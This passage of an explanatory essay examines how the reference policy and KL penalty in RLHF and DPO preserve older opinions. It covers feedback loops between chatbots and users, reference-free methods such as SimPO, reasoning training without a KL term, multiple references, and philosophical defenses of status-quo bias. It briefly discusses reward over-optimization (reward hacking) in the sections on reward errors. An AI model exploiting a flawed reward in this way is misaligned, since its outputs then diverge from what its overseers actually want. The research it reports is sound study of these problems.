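| Votes used in training | Version | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current century | iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 |
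| Current century | independent | 4.28 | 6.91 |
| First-order forecast | iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 |
| First-order forecast | independent | 6.24 | 6.78 |
| Second-order forecast | iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 |
| Second-order forecast | independent | 6.75 | 6.62 |

The RLHF results appear to confirm that a model follows its voters better when it returns to a fixed starting point. However, repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and the researchers scored any century in which this happened as zero. A low score may therefore reflect this failure rather than the influence of old votes. With DPO, the iterative version did slightly better in every case, the opposite of what the formulas suggest, but the differences are too small to mean much.

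The historical voters are also weak substitutes for real ones. Every model began as Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text, and Qiu and colleagues, who call their results exploratory, acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On some groups of moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. A model could therefore score well without following any change, so this is a poor test of whether old defaults persist.

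An AI system that keeps up with current values can still reinforce the status quo, so a further test let the system's answers influence the simulated humans. At each step, the researchers fine-tuned the model representing humanity on answers from both the next century's model and the AI system. The training methods that completed this test scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45 for how well the simulated humans kept up with actual history. The published scores include no run without an AI system, so they don't show whether its influence slowed moral change.

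### When the model influences the voters

A fixed reference lets each new model follow voters' preferences, but the previous model may already have influenced those preferences. In the third cursive vote, 70% of people have come to prefer yes, while the deployed model still outputs no 99.8% of the time. If it persuaded 36% of the people who prefer yes to switch back to no, then no would still make up half of the next model's output, even with a fixed reference and β = 0.1.

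Deployed models can also change the next reference through the text they generate. Suppose developers train a new reference on recent text, a quarter of it from the deployed model and the rest matching current opinion. The new reference would say no 47% of the time, although only 30% of people would. Here, the deployed model's text preserves the outcome of the previous vote and has little to do with the original corpus. Similarly, developers have already used GPT-3.5's conversations as SFT data for other models.

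Research on this wider loop concerns how people and models influence each other, and doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define *lock-in* as a state in which certain beliefs become dominant and persistent while alternatives dwindle or vanish. They argue that the loop can lock a population into false beliefs, and support this with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real chat logs.

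In the mathematical model, people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making noisy measurements. The AI learns from people's beliefs and reports back, but people treat its report as independent evidence. Confidence then grows as follows, where N counts the people and the AI together:

1. Each person's confidence comes from their own measurements plus λ₂ times the AI's confidence, where λ₂ is how far people trust the AI.
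2. The AI's confidence comes from its own measurements plus λ₁ times the confidence of all N − 1 people, where λ₁ is how far it trusts each of them.
3. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the confidence already in circulation by (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂.

If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Early errors become permanent because later evidence has too little weight to correct them. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 if both levels of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each member of a large group less, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Their theorem also applies to any departure from the exact truth, however small, so it doesn't establish that the error will be large.

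The simulations used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people with opinions drawn from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, another copy of the model read everyone's opinion and issued a summary while posing as an expert, and the simulated people revised their views. The group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

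Simple averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so something else pushed it to one side. It could have been the model's own opinion, since the same model played the expert and every member of the public. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence. The model wasn't trained between rounds, so there was no reference policy.

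The chat logs came from WildChat, which covers a year of conversations on a free site offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, then removed many that looked automated. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion.

For these concepts, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger evidence came from three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in the main measure of variety turned downward at all three. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for differences between individuals and for time. All six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The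 decline in the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

The evidence for a causal effect is the timing. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. Qiu and colleagues caution that something else could have changed around the same time, and say they don't know why variety dropped. They add that users may have divided their work differently between the two models, and that four months of GPT-4 data are missing.

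Even if the new versions did cause the drops, the reason might not be that people's opinions entered the training data. A new version may also refuse more requests, write differently or be better at certain tasks, and any of these could change what people ask. Questions are an imperfect guide to beliefs too, since a person can ask about fewer political topics without changing their mind.

To establish the whole loop, researchers would have to trace an opinion from a model to its users, and from those users into a later model's training. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, then compare what those users and the others come to believe.

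## Training with no reference or with several, and the case for keeping one

Even with a moving reference, each round of training has a default. Developers can instead drop the reference, as many now do when they train models to reason, or penalize distance from several references at once. Both options can weaken the default, but neither reliably removes it, and both can lose some of the protection that a single reference provides.

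### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO, which has no reference policy, in *SimPO* (2024). From each answer's average log-probability per token, it predicts that a labeler prefers y_w to y_l with probability

σ( (c/|y_w|) · ln π(y_w) − (c/|y_l|) · ln π(y_l) − m ),

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens, c sets the scale, and m is a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Meng and colleagues reported higher scores than DPO on several chat benchmarks.

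Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive this loss from an objective that rewards entropy instead of penalizing distance from a reference. Preference matching uses the same kind of objective, but with an entropy weight of 1, whereas SimPO's weight is c/|y|. For two answers of equal length, and with no margin, the optimum is

π(rival)/π(established) = [p/(1 − p)]^(|y|/c).

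The reference odds no longer appear, so the required majority is 50%. But the model then gives the majority's answer almost every time. If c is 2 and both answers are 100 tokens long, a 55% vote produces odds of about 23,000 to one in favor of the majority's answer.

That is where training would end if run to completion. In practice, SimPO starts from the SFT model and may stop well short of that point, which is one reason it moved opinions so little in some of Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

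### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when a model writes new answers throughout training. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimized the reward at every entropy weight tested. At 10⁻⁷ it did reasonably well, but it won about 50% of comparisons even with an entropy weight of zero, so the entropy bonus can't explain the success. The SFT model won 30–35%, and well-behaved runs with a KL penalty won 50–55%.

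None of the larger models trained this way beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, the same model did well at a rate 20 times as high. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed, probably because a model that drifts into strange text also becomes less predictable. If so, an entropy bonus can encourage the drift it is meant to prevent.

A KL penalty does not always prevent over-optimization either. Two of the KL-penalized runs differed only in β, and one of them over-optimized. Given these results and SimPO's success on fixed data, Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization. With the smaller model, SimPO failed at every margin at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. A lower learning rate can therefore partly substitute for a reference. These experiments covered only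 two small models and one task.

### Reasoning training without a KL term

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the KL term in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. They argued that the model has no learned reward to exploit when a program can check whether an answer is correct. Removing the term also saved memory and computation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed it in *DAPO* (2025) because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point.

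Several model developers have since done the same. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the KL term from that model's reinforcement learning on math, science, code and tool use to speed up improvement. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, include neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. He also worked on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, which has no KL penalty in its final version because a small one made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Most RLHF on human preferences still uses the penalty.

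Some reasoning projects still need a KL penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that without the penalty entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. The generation and training software also assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models rewarded for their own certainty and reports that a KL coefficient of only 0.005 slowed their collapse at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

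These failures concern the stability of training, which a penalty can improve without keeping the policy close to an old model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed on tasks with rare rewards unless the researchers penalized divergence from the recent snapshot of the policy that had generated the current answers. That penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. Lambert describes a similar trend in long tasks that use tools, where developers now worry more about drift from the model that generated the samples than about drift from the original model.

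A published β doesn't fully describe a KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a Qwen model on math problems with several ways of coding the KL term, all at β = 0.1. The versions that gave the correct gradient on average always outperformed the one that didn't.

GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty from one stage but used a very similar one at the end of training. To recover skills lost along the way, they used the final models from earlier stages as teachers and replaced the usual reward signal with ln(π_teacher/π) for each token. Averaged over the new model's own answers, this is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher). The final stage therefore applies a KL penalty with no reward to weigh against it, and at its optimum the model would copy the teacher for each kind of prompt.

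### Why a model stays near its starting point

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning often leaves a model close to where it began. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL term. At the same level of performance on the new task, SFT damaged the model's other skills much more than GRPO did.

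They attribute this to GRPO training on answers the model writes itself. Suppose a model correctly solves an equation by factoring 60% of the time and by the quadratic formula 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. Training rewards every correct solution equally.

1. The model writes three solutions by factoring for every one by the formula.
2. Training reinforces both kinds and suppresses the incorrect ones.
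3. The model ends up factoring 75% of the time and using the formula 25% of the time, which is still three to one.

The KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, and no policy that is always correct can be closer. SFT on a textbook that uses only the formula would also make the model always correct, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.609.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies meets certain conditions, this kind of training converges to the closest policy that is always correct. A KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so dropping the penalty doesn't change which of them is favored.

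Dropping the KL penalty does remove the established answer's protection against a rival with a higher reward. If the reward model scores "no" even slightly above "yes" on the cursive question, a perfect optimizer without a penalty always answers "no". As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an objective with β = 0 does not involve the base model. How much of the old opinion survives then depends on when training stops and whether the model ever writes the rival answer during training.

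Shenfeld and colleagues tested their explanation with two more methods. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which used answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether training also penalizes bad ones. Divergence from the original model on the new task predicted the loss of other skills, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The experiments tested skills such as coding and common sense, so the results may not carry over to opinions.

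### Several references at once

A developer who wants to keep the penalty can spread the default over several models. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, give the exact optimum when training penalizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from K references. With weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, it is

π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · … · π_K(y)^w_K · exp(r(y)/β).

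The proof uses the fact that the weighted sum of the references' logarithms is the logarithm of their weighted product. The separate penalties therefore amount to one penalty toward the references' geometric mean, as in He and colleagues' method with two references.

In a vote between two answers, the combined reference odds are the weighted geometric mean of each reference's odds, and the rest of the formula stays the same. If one reference answers yes to cursive 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, equal weights give combined odds of 1, and the required majority falls to 50% at every β.

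Aminian and colleagues also solve the problem for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), in which case the references combine into their ordinary average, the *arithmetic mean*. The two means can differ greatly when one reference is very one-sided:

| First reference, yes | Second reference, yes | Geometric mean, yes | Arithmetic mean, yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 25% | 63.4% | 57.5% |
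| 99.9% | 25% | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

An answer is possible under the geometric mean only if every reference gives it some probability, whereas under the arithmetic mean one reference is enough.

The reversed penalty also limits how much advantage a default can have. The solution implies that two answers tie when their rewards differ by 2β times the difference in their reference probabilities. This gap can't exceed 2β, so at β = 0.1 the required majority is at most 55%, however one-sided the reference. But learning may be slower. Aminian and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the shortfall from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/n under the ordinary penalty, but their guarantee for the reversed penalty is only 1/√n.

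### Who would choose the references

Aminian and colleagues take the weights as given, but the weights can decide which answer is the default. If one reference answers yes 90% of the time and another 25% of the time, their weighted geometric mean favors yes when the first has more than a third of the weight and no when it has less.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers faced a similar choice about skills. They trained separate experts in fields such as math and coding, then trained the final model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. The weights typically depend on each expert's importance, and the developers intend the model to follow whichever expert suits the prompt. Tests can show which expert is best at math, but no comparable test can show which reference has the right view of cursive.

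Developers could build one reference for each community and weight each by population. But if the references were combined with a geometric mean, even a small community could block an answer by giving it a tiny probability. Suppose there are ten communities of equal size. Nine of their references give "no" a probability of 30%, and the tenth gives it 10⁻²⁰. The combined reference then gives "no" a probability of 0.46%, compared with 27% under the arithmetic mean. Communities would therefore have a reason to submit references more extreme than their real views.

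For a question with two answers, taking the median of the ten references would largely remove this incentive, by the same reasoning as Moulin's rule for room temperatures. But it isn't clear how to take a median of references for open-ended text, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a community.

### Errors in the reward

The main argument for staying close to a single reference is that a learned reward becomes unreliable far from its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller ones.

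The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true improvement under reinforcement learning followed

d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. This reaches its maximum at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. In other words, moving to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence would undo the whole improvement.

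In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, and its effect was similar to stopping training earlier. They cautioned that this could depend on the training settings. Later work suggests the penalty is more useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reference resets with a schedule of falling β that had the same optimum in each round. The resets did better, which the researchers attribute to the penalty keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate.

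This is a strong reason for caution about answers that the reference almost never produces, but a much weaker reason to favor yes over no on cursive. If developers draw pairs of answers from a reference that produces yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, 18% of the pairs contain one of each, so the reward model can be trained on many comparisons between them. If the reference produces no once in a million times, only about two pairs in a million contain both answers.

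Aminian and colleagues' bound reflects the same distinction, because it grows in proportion to the largest ratio between the new policy's probability for an answer and the reference's. A policy that always answers "no" has a ratio of 10 in the first case and a million in the second, so the same guarantee takes 100,000 times as many comparisons. A reward's reliability depends on the number of relevant comparisons, so collecting more of them about a rare answer reduces the need for a default.

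### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offer a different defense in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the prior odds by how much better one predicts the evidence than the other. The optimal policy has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Read this way, the penalty is part of the goal, because training without it would discard what the model knew about language.

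The analogy to a prior works well for fluency, which a model could hardly learn from comparisons alone. It is less clear what the prior describes when an answer is disputed. A reference that answers yes 90% of the time reflects how often yes appeared in the training text, which isn't the same as a 90% chance that yes is correct. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which shows that how common an answer is can differ widely from how likely it is to be correct.

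Suppose, however, that the prior does give "no" a 10% chance of being correct. Ten voters judge the question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and seven choose "no". Each vote for "no" multiplies the odds that "no" is correct by 1.5, and each vote for "yes" divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore rise from 1/9 to 1.5⁴/9, which is a 36% chance that "no" is correct. If 70 of 100 voters choose "no", the odds become 1.5⁴⁰/9, or over a million to one.

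Because the KL formula uses only the share of votes, a developer who wanted its result to match Bayes' rule would need a β of 0.52 for ten voters and 0.052 for a hundred.

### Knowledge that a small panel lacks

Conservatives since Edmund Burke have argued that customs can contain more knowledge than any one generation can reason out. Some text contains such knowledge too. Most recipes for dried kidney beans include boiling them hard for at least ten minutes, because the raw beans contain a toxin that a slow cooker may not destroy. A panel that doesn't know this might well prefer a simpler recipe that puts the beans straight into the slow cooker.

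Suppose the reference recommends boiling 95% of the time and 80% of the panel prefers the shortcut. At β = 0.1, the model recommends the shortcut 99.998% of the time. It recommends boiling in most answers only if β is above 0.47, several times the usual value. The argument may be sound, but the penalty at its usual strength does very little to protect this kind of inherited knowledge.

Raising β would also protect other majorities' habits. At β = 0.47, the rival on the cursive question would need 74% of the votes, even if its opponents knew nothing the panel didn't. Asking a toxicologist to check recipes would protect cooks without affecting the cursive question.

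Inherited practice also deserves more trust where people have noticed the consequences of bad answers. Cooks who skipped the boiling became ill, and many recipe writers learned from that. Opinions about cursive seldom get such a clear test.

### Would we resist a move in the other direction?

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status-quo bias. People who think raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they object to both changes, they should explain why the present value is the best one, or at least why a change in either direction would do harm. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people would neither raise nor lower.

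Caution about fluency easily passes the test for status-quo bias. Developers would object to a reference that wrote fewer grammatical sentences but would welcome one that wrote more, so they have no special attachment to the current number. Caution about reward errors opposes movement in every direction, but it also passes, because the reward model is most accurate near its training data. That reason doesn't favor the current reference in particular, since the same caution would apply to a new one if developers collected new comparisons around it.

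Suppose someone objects to lowering the reference's share of yes answers on cursive from 90% to 75%. If they would welcome raising it to 97%, they have a view about cursive and can vote for it like anyone else. If they would oppose that change too, they need a reason to think that 90% is about right. The known causes of that figure, such as when a crawl ended and how much each side wrote, don't show that it is.

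Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons for favoring the status quo, including long adaptation, transition costs and the risk of unknown effects. Adaptation corresponds to the argument that the reference policy holds inherited knowledge. Transition costs are small when developers can change the mixture of training text before they train a new model. Risk is a stronger reason, because a model used by millions of people could change what they believe, and a gradual change would be easier to reverse. But this supports moving slowly from the answers people currently receive, which may differ from the reference policy's answers.

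Their *double reversal test* is for people who still oppose both changes. Suppose a flood of machine-written articles is about to raise the reference's share of yes from 90% to 97%. To prevent this, developers reduce the weight of all articles in favor of cursive by a factor of 3.6. Later the flood ends, and the share would fall to about 71% if the developers kept the lower weight. If they see no need to restore the old weight, that suggests 71% would have been an acceptable reference all along. If they insist on returning to 90%, they have to explain what is special about it.

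### Conservatism about value

Jacob Nebel (2015) replies in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that favoring the status quo can be rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that valuable things deserve some loyalty because they exist, even if something slightly better could replace them. Someone might reasonably refuse to exchange an old family house for a better one, and so fail the reversal test without misjudging either house.

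A teacher might likewise admit that nobody would invent cursive today and still want children to learn it, because generations have written letters that way. If Nebel is right, her preference needs no further defense.

That doesn't mean the model should start at 90% yes. The teacher can express her loyalty in the vote, so giving yes a head start would count it twice. Nebel's argument also applies to valuable things that exist now, whereas a reference reflects what people wrote in the past. If schools had dropped cursive ten years ago, the same loyalty could be a reason to leave the new curriculum alone, but a reference based on the old text would still favor bringing the lessons back.

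The argument is stronger when the people who value a practice have no say in the feedback. If a few dozen contractors in other countries judge answers about a local custom, a default could protect the people who live with it. But the default would have to come from those people, and a mixture of web pages and chatbot answers may represent them no better than the contractors do. Asking them directly would be better where developers can do it.

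Developers can keep the penalty's protection for fluency without accepting the reference's balance of opinion. They could fine-tune the reference on equally well-written answers for and against cursive until it gives each side half the time. The penalty would still discourage gibberish, and the required majority on cursive would be 50% at any β. But someone would have to decide which questions to balance this way. An even split is reasonable for cursive but would give a false claim about kidney beans far more support than it has now.
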